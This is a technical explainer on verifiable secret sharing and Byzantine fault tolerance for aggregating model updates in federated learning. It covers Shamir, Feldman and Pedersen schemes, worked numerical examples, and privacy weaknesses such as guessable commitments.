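# Byzantine fault-tolerant verifiable secret sharing for aggregating model updates in federated learning

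## Federated learning, secret sharing and Byzantine faults

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as hospitals, banks or mobile phone users. Each owner, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting numbers, called its update. However, an update can reveal the data behind it, and a dishonest participant can damage the shared model by sending a harmful update or lying in the messages it exchanges.

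Byzantine fault-tolerant verifiable secret sharing uses cryptography to address both. Each participant splits its update into shares and gives one to every participant. A small group that pools its shares learns nothing about the update. Published values called commitments let the recipients check that the shares belong together, and a consensus protocol ensures that all honest participants work from the same commitments. The participants add up the shares they hold and recover only the average of the updates. "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, describes a participant that may deviate from the protocol in any way, including lying, staying silent and colluding with others. Below, n is the number of participants, f is the maximum number that may be Byzantine, and d is the number of parameters in the model.

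### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind, with a central server to coordinate the work. At the start of a round the server sends the current model, a vector w of d parameters, to a random selection of participants. Participant i works through its local data in small batches. After each batch b it moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of the loss ℓ, the measure of the model's error:

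w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b),

where η is the learning rate. After one or more passes over its data the participant returns its own version of the model, wᵢ, and the server forms the weighted average

w_new = Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) wᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of training examples that participant i holds and m is the total. If all participants hold equally many examples, the new model is simply the sum of the wᵢ divided by n. The next round starts from it.

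In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each participant takes no local steps and returns a single gradient. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local steps in federated averaging cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

Averaging whole models works reliably only if all clients start the round with the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images each. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but it had a clearly lower loss than either network alone when they had started from the same ones.

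A round can also run without a server, as Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *EByFTVeS* (2025). Every participant sends its contribution to all the others over authenticated channels and computes the average itself, so nobody has to trust a server operator. But no single machine decides which messages count, so two honest participants could count different messages and start the next round from different models.

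### What an update reveals

In some models the leak is obvious. McMahan and colleagues mention a language model that represents a text by the set of words in it. The gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the user's text, so it reveals which words the user has typed.

The gradients of a neural network's first layer can reveal training examples. A typical neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If only one example x in the batch activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is a number. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover x exactly.

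*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) applies this division repeatedly. After recovering one example, the attacker computes its contribution to the gradient and subtracts it. Some neurons that two examples had activated then contain the contribution of only one, so the attacker can recover that example too and repeat the process. A server that merely observed one honest training step recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, together with their labels. The conditions suited the attacker, since the network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and was still at its random starting values, and the participant returned a single gradient.

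Deployed systems are usually harder to attack because they tend to run federated averaging with several local steps, which *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports makes reconstruction significantly more difficult. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied a different attack, in which the server adjusts a guessed image until the image's gradient matches the one it received. They judge such reconstruction improbable against modern, performance-optimised image models, even from a batch of one image. Their conclusion does not cover attackers who tamper with the model, attackers who already have good statistical knowledge of the participants' data, or data other than images.

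Uncertainty about the risk has also had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project ended without an extension.

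Whether an update leaks depends on the architecture, the batch size, the training settings and the attacker's skill, and a hospital can hardly assess all of these in advance. Secret sharing avoids this risk for individual updates because nobody else ever holds one, but the average is still visible. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that hiding individual updates does not by itself stop membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Designers therefore often also use differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to the result.

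### From real numbers to integers modulo a prime

Updates consist of real numbers, whereas secret sharing needs a finite set of whole numbers. The usual choice is the field of integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every sum or product keeps only its remainder after division by p. So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, describe a conversion that many protocols could use as it stands. The participant multiplies each entry x of its update by a whole number q and rounds the product at random to a neighbouring integer:

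- qx becomes ⌊qx⌋ with probability 1 − (qx − ⌊qx⌋);
- qx becomes ⌊qx⌋ + 1 with probability qx − ⌊qx⌋.

Here ⌊qx⌋ is the largest integer that does not exceed qx. With q = 100, the entry 0.374 becomes 37 with probability 0.6 and 38 with probability 0.4, which averages 37.4, so the rounding is unbiased. Ordinary rounding would turn an entry of 0.003 into 0 in every training round, and the entry would never affect the model. Random rounding turns it into 0.01 in about three rounds out of ten. This adds noise with a variance of at most 1/(4q²) per entry, so a larger q gives a more precise result. So and colleagues rely on the rounding being unbiased in their proof that training converges.

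A negative integer takes the form of the prime minus its absolute value: −5 becomes p − 5. When the participants read the final sum, they take values below (p − 1)/2 as they stand and subtract p from the rest. This gives the right answer only if the true sum is small enough. Suppose that every entry lies between −R and R, with qR a whole number. The sum over n participants then has a magnitude of at most nqR, and it suffices that

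nqR < (p − 1)/2.

For 40 participants, q = 1,000 and R = 1, any prime above 80,001 is large enough, although the commitments usually require a far larger one for other reasons. If the prime is too small, the sum wraps around. For example, with p = 101, a true sum of 60 is decoded as −41. The inequality rules out wraparound only when every participant is honest, because a Byzantine participant can ignore the agreed range and share any number from 0 to p − 1.

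### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a number among n holders so that any t + 1 of them can recover it while any t of them learn nothing. The number t + 1 is the threshold. In federated learning each participant takes a turn as dealer, which means that it divides up its own update. For one entry s of the converted update, the dealer draws t coefficients a₁, …, aₜ uniformly at random from 0 to p − 1 and forms the polynomial

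P(z) = s + a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₜzᵗ (mod p).

The secret is the constant term, P(0), and participant j receives P(j) as its share. The prime must exceed n so that every participant has its own non-zero point. An update has d entries, so the dealer uses d polynomials, one per entry, and each share is a vector of d numbers.

Any t + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree at most t, just as two points fix a straight line. A set S of t + 1 participants can therefore recover the secret with Lagrange's interpolation formula, evaluated at zero:

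s = Σ_{i∈S} P(i) · Π_{j∈S, j≠i} j/(j − i) (mod p),

where dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse modulo p.

Suppose an attacker holds only t shares. For every candidate secret s′ between 0 and p − 1, exactly one polynomial of degree at most t passes through the t known points and takes the value s′ at zero. The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly, so all p of these polynomials are equally likely, and the shares give the attacker no information about which candidate is the secret. This holds however much computing power the attacker has. The argument covers only the shares, but the commitments that a dealer publishes with them need a separate argument.

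### Adding shares adds secrets

Let dealers 1 to n share the secrets s₁, …, sₙ with the polynomials P₁, …, Pₙ, and let P be the sum of these polynomials. Then, modulo p,

P(j) = P₁(j) + … + Pₙ(j),

P(0) = P₁(0) + … + Pₙ(0) = s₁ + … + sₙ.

Participant j can add the shares it holds to compute P(j), its aggregate share. Since P also has degree at most t, any t + 1 aggregate shares recover P(0), the sum of the secrets. The method depends on being able to recover this sum without recovering any individual secret.

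A small example has four participants, t = 1, p = 101 and q = 100. The model has one parameter, and the updates are 0.12, −0.05, 0.09 and 0.04.

| Dealer | Secret | Polynomial | Share for 1 | Share for 2 | Share for 3 | Share for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 + 30z | 42 | 72 | 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 96 (for −5) | 96 + 47z | 42 | 89 | 35 | 82 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 + 88z | 97 | 84 | 71 | 58 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 + 15z | 19 | 34 | 49 | 64 |
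| Sum | 20 | 20 + 79z | 99 | 77 | 55 | 33 |

Participants 2 and 4 can recover the sum from their aggregate shares: 77 · 4/(4 − 2) + 33 · 2/(2 − 4) = 154 − 33 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. Dividing by n = 4 and by q = 100 gives 0.05, the correct average.

The calculation fails if the two have added shares from different sets of dealers. Suppose participant 2 never received its share from dealer 4 and adds only the other three, which gives 43. Interpolation then yields 2 · 43 − 33 = 53, which represents −48. The correct sum is 20 with dealer 4 and 16 without. Honest participants must therefore agree on one list of dealers before they add their shares.

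Protocols outside this family also add shares before reconstructing the result. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), each participant splits its model between two servers by additive sharing, in which the pieces sum to the secret. The servers add the pieces they receive, and the participants reconstruct only the global model. Additive sharing needs every piece for reconstruction, so a round cannot finish if either server fails. Shamir's scheme can still reconstruct the sum with up to n − t − 1 aggregate shares missing.

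### Kinds of fault

Five things can go wrong in a round, and they call for different remedies. The mildest is a dropout, where a participant stops responding, perhaps because a phone has lost its connection. A participant that drops out is not necessarily dishonest. If D participants drop out, the sum can still be recovered as long as t + 1 correct aggregate shares arrive.

A curious participant or server follows every rule but tries to infer other people's data from the messages it receives. It learns nothing from one share if t is at least 1. Colluders can pool their shares, so t must be at least the size of the largest group that might collude. If all Byzantine participants may work together, then t ≥ f. With a larger t, recovering the average takes more correct aggregate shares. Papers also differ on who may collude. The server and participants cannot collude in the model used by So and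 colleagues. Li and colleagues have no server, but they allow Byzantine participants to work with an eavesdropper who can delay or delete messages.

Byzantine participants can send false protocol messages. A dealer can send out shares that do not all lie on one polynomial of degree t, so that different groups would recover different secrets. It can also equivocate, sending different versions of the same message to different participants. Later in the round, a participant can submit a wrong aggregate share. If participant 4 in the example reported 50 instead of 33, the recovered sum would be 3 instead of 20, and Shamir's formula has no check that would detect the error.

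A dealer can choose an update that damages the model and still follow the sharing protocol, so every check on the shares succeeds. Detecting the poisoned update requires comparing it with the others. The standard defences do this by looking for outliers among visible updates, but the updates must stay hidden to protect privacy. This is the conflict that So and colleagues set out to resolve.

The published protocols count faults differently. So and colleagues set separate limits for Byzantine, colluding and dropped-out participants. Li and colleagues use one limit, f ≤ (n − 1)/3, for all compromised participants, including those who only stay silent.

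### Network timing

A participant that hears nothing from another cannot always tell a dropout from a slow connection. What it may conclude depends on the network, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, a paper of 1988, gave the definitions on which later protocols build. In a synchronous network, a known upper limit Δ holds for the time that a message takes to arrive. Silence after the deadline proves that the sender is at fault. (The full definition also limits how much faster one processor can run than another.)

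In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually, but there is no upper limit on how long they take. Participants therefore cannot tell whether a silent participant has crashed or is only slow, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee that they reach agreement if even one of them may crash.

A partially synchronous network lies between a synchronous and an asynchronous one. Either message delays have a fixed limit that nobody knows, or a known limit Δ holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. A sound protocol for such a network never lets honest participants disagree, however late messages arrive, but it guarantees progress only once the network has stabilised.

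In a synchronous network with digital signatures, agreement is possible with any number of faults. Dwork and colleagues showed that under the weaker assumption of partial synchrony, agreement requires n ≥ 3f + 1 participants when f of them may be Byzantine, even with signatures. Li and colleagues assume partial synchrony with a global stabilisation time, so their protocol needs at least four participants to withstand one that is Byzantine.

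A strict deadline for shares can exclude an honest hospital with a slow connection, and training then loses data that only this hospital holds. Without a deadline, a dishonest dealer can withhold its shares until it has learned something about the other updates.

### A round in five steps

The protocols differ in detail, but a complete round has the following outline.

1. **Train.** Each participant computes its update from the current model and its own data. The property at stake is independence: no participant should be able to choose its update in the light of the others.
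2. **Share and commit.** Each participant converts its update to integers modulo p, acts as dealer, and publishes commitments to its polynomials. This step needs agreement, so that all honest participants hold the same commitments from the same dealers.
3. **Check.** Each participant tests the shares it has received against the commitments. The shares must be checkable in this way without revealing the update.
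4. **Add.** The participants settle which dealers to accept, and each adds the shares from those dealers. Here the protocol needs a way to exclude harmful updates, since anything in the sum will reach the model.
5. **Recover and average.** The participants, or a server, interpolate the sum from the aggregate shares, convert it back to real numbers and divide by the number of accepted dealers. This step needs recoverability: the correct sum must emerge although D participants have dropped out and up to f may submit false aggregate shares.

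The order of the last two steps matters for privacy. Li and colleagues also describe a more basic scheme in which participants recover every dealer's update before averaging them. This lets every participant see every update, so the secret sharing provides no privacy. In EByFTVeS itself, the dealer encrypts each share for its recipient, and participants publish only aggregate shares.

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. In 1985 Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*, pointed out that a dishonest dealer could hand out pieces that define no secret, and introduced verifiable secret sharing (VSS) to prevent this. They wanted people on a network to be able to vote or toss coins without being influenced by one another's messages. Federated learning raises the same concern about the independence of updates. The computation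 in their scheme grew exponentially with the number of faults, so it was suitable only when there were few faults. In 2020, So and colleagues applied VSS to model updates in BREA, a protocol in which a single server also removes outliers without seeing the updates. In 2025 Li and colleagues removed the server and sent shares and commitments through BFT consensus, a protocol that keeps honest participants in agreement on one ordered list of messages. They did this because they had found an attack on earlier designs in which a dealer delays its shares and tailors them to what the others have already sent.

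## How a participant checks its share

A participant sees only its own share, so it cannot tell whether the dealer's shares all lie on one polynomial of degree t. In the earlier example with four participants, dealer 1 should send the shares 42, 72, 1 and 31. If it sends participant 4 the share 41 instead of 31, participants 1 and 2 would recover the secret 12, which stands for 0.12, but participants 2 and 4 would recover 2, which stands for 0.02. VSS lets participant 4 detect the false share on arrival, using only that share and some values the dealer has published.

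### What VSS guarantees

A VSS scheme has a sharing phase and a recovery phase, and it meets three conditions:

1. If the dealer is honest, every honest participant accepts its share, and recovery yields the dealer's secret s.
2. If the honest participants accept the dealer's shares, there is a single value s* that any t + 1 correct shares will recover. This holds even if the dealer is Byzantine and works with other Byzantine participants.
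3. If the dealer is honest, t or fewer participants cannot learn s from their shares and the published commitments.

The dealer therefore cannot change the secret after the sharing phase. Recovering it takes t + 1 correct shares, so if f participants are Byzantine and D honest ones drop out, the remaining honest participants can recover s* as long as n − f − D ≥ t + 1. In their experiments with BREA, So and colleagues used n = 40, f = 12 and t = 7, which means there were 28 honest participants and recovery needed eight correct shares.

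The guarantee matters in federated learning because, if every accepted dealer's shares are valid, every group of t + 1 honest participants recovers the same sum of model updates.

VSS does not guarantee that s* is an honest update. If dealer 4 in the example shares 24 instead of 4 and computes its shares correctly, every check succeeds, and the average doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Excluding such updates requires separate tests.

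### Feldman's check

The standard check comes from Feldman's 1987 paper, *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*. In this protocol, the dealer sends its messages once, and each participant then checks its share alone. Feldman wanted a building block for tasks such as secret bidding and fair voting.

The check uses a group of order p, whose p elements are the powers g⁰, g¹, g², up to g^(p−1) of a generator g. The powers then repeat because g^p = 1. One way to build such a group is to choose a larger prime λ for which p divides λ − 1 and compute powers of a suitable g modulo λ. Many newer systems use points on an elliptic curve instead. In either case, computing g^x from x is easy. Cryptographers believe that recovering x from g^x, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible in a well-chosen large group when x is random.

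The dealer has the polynomial P(z) = s + a₁z + … + aₜzᵗ. Besides sending each participant its share, it publishes one commitment per coefficient:

C₀ = g^s, C₁ = g^a₁, …, Cₜ = g^aₜ.

Participant j raises g to the power of its share and tests whether

g^P(j) = C₀ · C₁^j · C₂^(j²) · … · Cₜ^(jᵗ).

The test works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. The right-hand side equals g raised to the power s + a₁j + a₂j² + … + aₜjᵗ, and this exponent is P(j). The participant has therefore evaluated the polynomial in the exponent without knowing any of its coefficients. Shares and exponents both wrap around at p, so the two sides still agree.

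For dealer 1 in the example, P(z) = 12 + 30z and p = 101. A suitable larger prime is λ = 607, since 606 = 6 · 101, and g = 64 generates a group of order 101. The dealer publishes C₀ = 64¹² = 247 and C₁ = 64³⁰ = 601, both modulo 607. Participant 3 holds the share 1, because 12 + 3 · 30 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. It computes 64¹ = 64 on the left and 247 · 601³ = 64 on the right, and accepts. For participant 4, the right side is 247 · 601⁴ = 223. The correct share, 31, gives 64³¹ = 223 on the left, but the false share, 41, gives 489, so participant 4 rejects it.

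The p powers of g are all different, so each commitment corresponds to exactly one exponent between 0 and p − 1. The published commitments therefore fix one polynomial of degree at most t, and only one value passes the test for each participant. Even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot make a second value pass, so Feldman's commitments are unconditionally binding. They hide the secret only to the extent that it is hard to compute s from C₀ = g^s.

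This check assumes that every participant has the same list of commitments. A dishonest dealer can send each participant a different list that matches that participant's false share, so the protocols also need participants to agree on a single list.

### Pedersen's blinding polynomial

A second scheme, from Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, hides the secret without relying on the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem. Each participant can still check its share alone, and a group smaller than the threshold gets no information about the secret.

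The scheme needs a second generator h of the same group, chosen so that nobody knows the number x for which h = g^x. The dealer draws a second random polynomial, the blinding polynomial

B(z) = b₀ + b₁z + … + bₜzᵗ,

and publishes

E₀ = g^s · h^b₀, E₁ = g^a₁ · h^b₁, …, Eₜ = g^aₜ · h^bₜ.

Participant j receives two numbers, P(j) and B(j), and tests whether

g^P(j) · h^B(j) = E₀ · E₁^j · E₂^(j²) · … · Eₜ^(jᵗ).

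On the right side of the equation, the exponents of g add up to P(j), as in Feldman's scheme, and those of h add up to B(j).

To see why E₀ hides s, take any other candidate s′. There is exactly one blinding number b′ that would have produced the same commitment, namely

b′ = b₀ + (s − s′)/x (mod p).

The dealer drew b₀ uniformly at random, so every candidate value of s is equally consistent with E₀. Even an observer who could easily compute discrete logarithms would learn nothing about s. The same holds for t colluding participants, because their t pairs of shares are one pair short of determining the two polynomials.

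Binding is now weaker. A dealer that found two different openings of one commitment, (s, b) and (s′, b′), could compute

x = (s − s′)/(b′ − b) (mod p),

which is the discrete logarithm of h. A dealer that cannot compute x therefore cannot find a second opening. If the dealer has chosen h itself, it may know x and can open its commitments however it likes, so the participants must obtain h in a way that rules this out.

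No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, because hiding requires that every candidate value have an opening and binding requires that only one does. A practical reason to prefer Pedersen's unconditionally hiding commitments for model updates is that the dealer has to be bound only until the round ends, whereas medical or financial data may remain sensitive for decades. If someone stores Feldman's commitments and learns to compute the discrete logarithms years later, they can read the old updates.

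Pedersen's scheme makes each share twice as long and requires more computation. He estimates roughly 2(t + 1) modular multiplications per bit of the secret, both for distributing the shares and for checking them.

### When a check fails

A successful check shows participant j only that its own share is correct. A failed check does not prove to anyone else that the dealer cheated, since participant j might be lying, so a protocol needs a rule for complaints. So and colleagues state only the condition that honest participants must be a majority of those who have not dropped out, or n > 2f + D. Li and colleagues have participants publish the results of their checks through the consensus protocol.

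*No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the protocol NoV, which uses Pedersen's scheme and a single server, handles bad shares. Dealers encrypt each share for its recipient and send it through the server. The server investigates only if the recovered sum does not match the commitments, so an honest round avoids the extra work. It then looks for participants whose aggregate shares are wrong and asks each to justify itself. An honest participant that received a bad share decrypts it for the server and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the decryption is correct, without revealing the decryption key. The server then checks the share itself and expels the dealer if the decryption is genuine and the share is false. Otherwise it expels the participant that complained.

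A malicious participant could complain about an honest dealer just to expose a share of that dealer's secret to the server. Xing and colleagues point out that this does little harm, because at most t participants are malicious and t shares of the secret reveal nothing about it. This argument relies on their assumption that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with any participant.

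### Model weights are easy to guess

BREA (So and colleagues) and EByFTVeS (Li and colleagues) both use Feldman's commitments. In BREA, the dealer publishes g^w for every entry w of its converted update. In EByFTVeS, the secret s consists of the participant's model parameters, and the dealer publishes g^s. Neither protocol adds a random number to these commitments.

So and colleagues argue that the commitments are safe because computing discrete logarithms is intractable, so nobody can recover w from g^w. Their formal privacy proof sets the commitments aside on this ground and covers only the shares and what participants compute from them. It correctly shows that t colluding participants learn nothing from those.

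The discrete logarithm assumption, however, concerns an exponent drawn at random from all p possibilities, whereas the exponents here come from a short, publicly known list. In the main experiments with BREA, So and colleagues set the quantisation parameter q to 1,024, so each entry becomes a multiple of 1/1,024. An entry between −1 and 1 can take only 2 · 1,024 + 1 = 2,049 values. An observer can compute g^v for all 2,049 values of v, store the results in a table, and look up each published commitment, which recovers w with certainty without computing a discrete logarithm.

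A larger group does not prevent the attack, because the table has 2,049 entries whether p has 32 bits or 3,000. One table works for all d parameters, all dealers and all rounds as long as g stays the same. Raising t does not help either, because the observer needs no shares. A single curious participant could read every other participant's update in full and then apply the inversion attacks described earlier. This attack is an inference from the published parameters, not the result of an experiment.

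Several obvious remedies fail:

- Random rounding does not help, since the observer recovers the rounded entry, which differs from the original by less than 1/1,024.
- Encrypting the shares, as Li and colleagues do, leaves the commitments readable.
- Withholding C₀ and publishing only C₁ to Cₜ is no use, because any participant with a correct share can solve the check equation for C₀.
- A finer quantisation makes the list longer but not long enough. General methods for computing discrete logarithms can search a range of W consecutive exponents in about √W steps. Even with q = 2³⁰, more than a billion levels per unit, an entry between −1 and 1 would take only about 46,000 steps.

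Li and colleagues prove that EByFTVeS keeps the dealers' secrets private if the underlying VSS scheme does. Feldman's scheme does not meet that condition when the secret is predictable, so the theorem gives no protection here, even if it is correct. The paper does not specify a quantisation, so the exact size of the table for EByFTVeS is unknown, but the attack works the same way for any short list of candidates.

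Pedersen's commitments fix this problem. In NoV the dealer publishes g^w · h^r for each parameter w, where r is the random constant term of the blinding polynomial. A table of guesses is useless because some r fits every guess. Two dealers with the same weight will also almost certainly publish different commitments. The dealer must draw a new r for every parameter in every round. If it reused an r, an observer could divide one commitment by the other, cancelling h^r and leaving g raised to the difference between the two weights. The observer could then easily look up that difference.

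NoV also uses the same commitments to prove that an update satisfies certain limits, so the dealer cannot have one update tested and share a different one.

### The size of the group

BREA's experiments use the prime p = 2³² − 5, the largest that fits in 32 bits. The commitments are elements of a group of order p, which is too small to hide even random exponents.

To find x from C = g^x, an attacker can write x = 65,536u + v, where u and v both lie between 0 and 65,535. The attacker stores g^v for every possible v, then repeatedly multiplies C by g^(−65,536). After u multiplications, the result equals g^v and appears in the table. Each stage takes at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 steps, about the square root of p, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A very large λ slows each multiplication but does not change how many are needed, which depends on the order p.

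If the group is small enough that an attacker can compute discrete logarithms, the attacker can recover all the coefficients from Feldman's commitments, including the random ones. Pedersen's commitments still hide the update, but a dealer can compute the discrete logarithm of h and open its commitments to different values, so the commitments are no longer binding.

This is a calculation from the published parameters. It does not affect So and colleagues' measurements of how quickly and accurately the model trained, but it means that a secure deployment cannot use the prime from those experiments.

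The square-root attack works in every group, so a security level of κ bits, meaning about 2^κ steps for the attacker, requires a group of order at least 2^(2κ). *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) sets this requirement for its protocol. The usual level of 128 bits requires an order near 2^256. Xing and colleagues implemented NoV with Curve25519, an elliptic curve whose group has an order slightly above 2^252.

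A larger group also makes the shares longer, because Feldman's check works only if shares and exponents are reduced modulo the same number. A protocol therefore can't keep 32-bit shares and use a 256-bit group only for the commitments. In the example, the polynomial gives 102 for participant 3, whose share is 102 mod 101, or 1. In a group of order 101, g¹ and g¹⁰² are equal, but in a larger group they are different, and the honest share would fail.

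Each number in a share must therefore grow from 32 to about 256 bits. For a model with one million parameters, the share for one recipient grows from 4 to 32 megabytes. With Pedersen's scheme, each recipient also needs the blinding share, which brings the total to 64 megabytes.

### One commitment for many parameters

Both schemes, as described so far, need t + 1 commitments for each of the d parameters. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues avoid this with a vector commitment, a single group element that binds the dealer to a whole list of numbers.

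The dealer cuts its update into K sub-vectors w₁ to w_K, each with L = d/K entries, and puts all of them into one polynomial whose coefficients are vectors:

F(z) = w₁ + w₂z + … + w_K z^(K−1) + r₁z^K + … + rₜz^(K+t−1).

The vectors r₁ to rₜ are random. Participant j receives F(j), which has L entries instead of d. Any t shares still reveal nothing about the update, but recovery now takes K + t correct shares instead of t + 1. This variant is called ramp secret sharing, and with K = 1 it is the same as Shamir's scheme. The number of sub-vectors, K, can be at most (n − D + 1)/2 − f − t. In one setting that Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues simulated, with n = 1,000, f = t = 100 and D = 200, K can be up to 200. For the image model ResNet34, with 21.8 million parameters, a sub-vector would then have 109,000 entries.

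Before training starts, a trusted authority chooses a secret number β and publishes

G₀ = g, G₁ = g^β, G₂ = g^(β²), …,

with at least one element for each entry of a sub-vector. The commitment to a vector v = (v₁, …, v_L) is

C(v) = G₀^v₁ · G₁^v₂ · … · G_(L−1)^v_L.

The commitment C(v) equals g raised to v₁ + v₂β + … + v_Lβ^(L−1). This exponent is the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of v, evaluated at the secret point β. The dealer can compute C(v) from the published elements without knowing β.

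The dealer publishes commitments C₁ to C_(K+t) to the coefficients of F, and participant j tests whether

C(F(j)) = C₁ · C₂^j · C₃^(j²) · … · C_(K+t)^(j^(K+t−1)).

The participant uses Feldman's check, with vectors in place of single numbers. A second round of sharing, which helps the server find outliers, adds more commitments. The number added depends on K and t but not on the length of the update.

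The commitment is binding only while β stays secret. If a dealer found two different vectors with the same commitment, the difference between their polynomials would be zero at β. The dealer could then factor the difference and find β among its roots, although β should be infeasible to compute from the published elements. Anyone who knows β can change a vector without changing its commitment by adding β to the first entry and subtracting 1 from the second, which changes the exponent by β − β = 0. The authority must therefore delete β after the setup. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues also allow for a distributed authority, so that the participants need not trust one party with β.

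### Guessing a whole vector

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues require the commitment to be deterministic, meaning the same vector always gives the same group element. They describe it as computationally hiding. Their proof starts with g^a for an unknown a and builds the commitment to a vector whose first entry is a and whose other entries are known. An adversary that could recover the vector from this commitment would learn a and so solve the discrete logarithm problem.

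As with BREA, the argument requires an unpredictable number, in this case a. It shows that nobody can recover a vector with a random entry, but an observer can still test a guess v by computing C(v) and comparing the result with the published commitment.

In practice this leaks far less than a separate commitment for each parameter, since the observer has to guess all the entries of a sub-vector at once. An observer that knows all but one entry can find the last by trying 2,049 values, again with q = 1,024 and entries between −1 and 1. If k entries are unknown, it can split them in half, tabulate the possible values of one half and search for matches with the other, which takes about 2,049^(k/2) steps. This reaches 2¹²⁸ at about 24 unknown entries, provided they are independent and all values are equally likely. Random rounding also happens to help, because an observer that knows the exact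 update still has to guess which way each entry was rounded.

Zeros are the exception, since zero always rounds to zero. The commitment to a sub-vector of zeros is g⁰ = 1, which anyone can recognise. In the language model mentioned earlier, the gradient is zero for every word the user has not typed. If a sub-vector covers only such words, its commitment reveals that the user typed none of them. An observer can also see when a sub-vector is the same in two rounds.

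A blinding entry would close this gap. The dealer would append one random number between 0 and p − 1 to every sub-vector and every random vector and include it in the commitment, using one more published element, G_L, which serves as h does in Pedersen's scheme. Each share would be one number longer. This repair follows from the algebra and is not part of ByzSecAgg as published.

### Cheaper proofs for vector commitments

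Vector commitments can also cover the shares themselves. The dealer commits to one vector containing every participant's share and gives each participant a short opening proof that its share is at the right position. To show that all the shares together form a valid sharing of one secret, the dealer adds a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was carried out correctly, without revealing its private inputs. Each participant then learns that the whole sharing is valid, whereas Feldman's check covers only its own share.

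Producing a separate opening proof for every entry takes a lot of computation. In *FlexProofs*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reduce this work with a two-layer commitment. They divide a vector of N entries into √N parts, commit to each part, and then commit to the list of those commitments. The committer proves the entries of that list correct in batches of b. A larger b reduces the number of computationally intensive group operations but lengthens the proof each participant receives.

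| Vector of 65,536 entries | FlexProofs, b = 32 | FlexProofs, b = 256 | HydraProofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | 0.83 s | 0.82 s | 0.82 s |
| Computing all proofs | 1.03 s | 0.23 s | 1.42 s |
| Checking one proof | 0.006 s | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Size of one proof | 8.91 KiB | 15.91 KiB | 5.53 KiB |

Liu and Zhang compare their scheme, FlexProofs, with an earlier one, HydraProofs. At b = 256, FlexProofs computes the proofs about six times as fast. Both schemes take equally long to commit, so FlexProofs is only about twice as fast for the two steps together (1.05 seconds against 2.24). The measurements used a single processor thread and an elliptic curve with about 100 bits of security, and they do not include the zkSNARK.

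Model updates produce much longer vectors. The largest one that Liu and Zhang tested had 2²⁴ entries, enough to hold 16 participants' shares of a model with about one million parameters. Committing to it took 116 seconds, and computing all the proofs took another 33. A dealer could reduce the time spent on proofs by using another version that Liu and Zhang describe, in which each participant receives one proof for its whole block of entries.

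Like ByzSecAgg, FlexProofs needs a trusted setup with a secret number that no attacker may ever learn, and its basic form does not hide the committed vector. Although a single share is a random number, t colluding participants can still test a guess at a dealer's secret. They can compute every other share from the guess and their own shares, then check the result against the commitment, because the commitment contains no randomness. A dealer sharing model updates would therefore need the zero-knowledge variant that Liu and Zhang describe, which replaces the commitments in the lower layer with hiding ones.

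## How participants agree on the same commitments

Feldman's check is reliable only if all honest participants hold the same list of commitments, but a Byzantine dealer can send different lists to different participants. Suppose dealer 1 in the four-participant example chooses two polynomials, 12 + 30z and 40 + 14z. It uses the first for itself and participant 2, and the second for participants 3 and 4.

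| Participant | Commitments C₀ and C₁ | Share | Left side of the check | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 and 601 | 42 | 339 | 339 |
| 2 | 247 and 601 | 72 | 394 | 394 |
| 3 | 93 and 450 | 82 | 570 | 570 |
| 4 | 93 and 450 | 96 | 346 | 346 |

Every check succeeds, but the shares define no single secret. Participants 1 and 2 would recover 12, participants 3 and 4 would recover 40, and participants 2 and 4 would recover 48. Each of the six pairs would recover a different value.

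Share checking needs a broadcast channel to rule out this kind of equivocation. The channel delivers the same message to every honest recipient. ByzSecAgg, the protocol with vector commitments, assumes that such a channel exists. A server that everyone trusts to follow the protocol can act as the channel. Without such a server, the participants have to build the channel from connections between pairs of machines.

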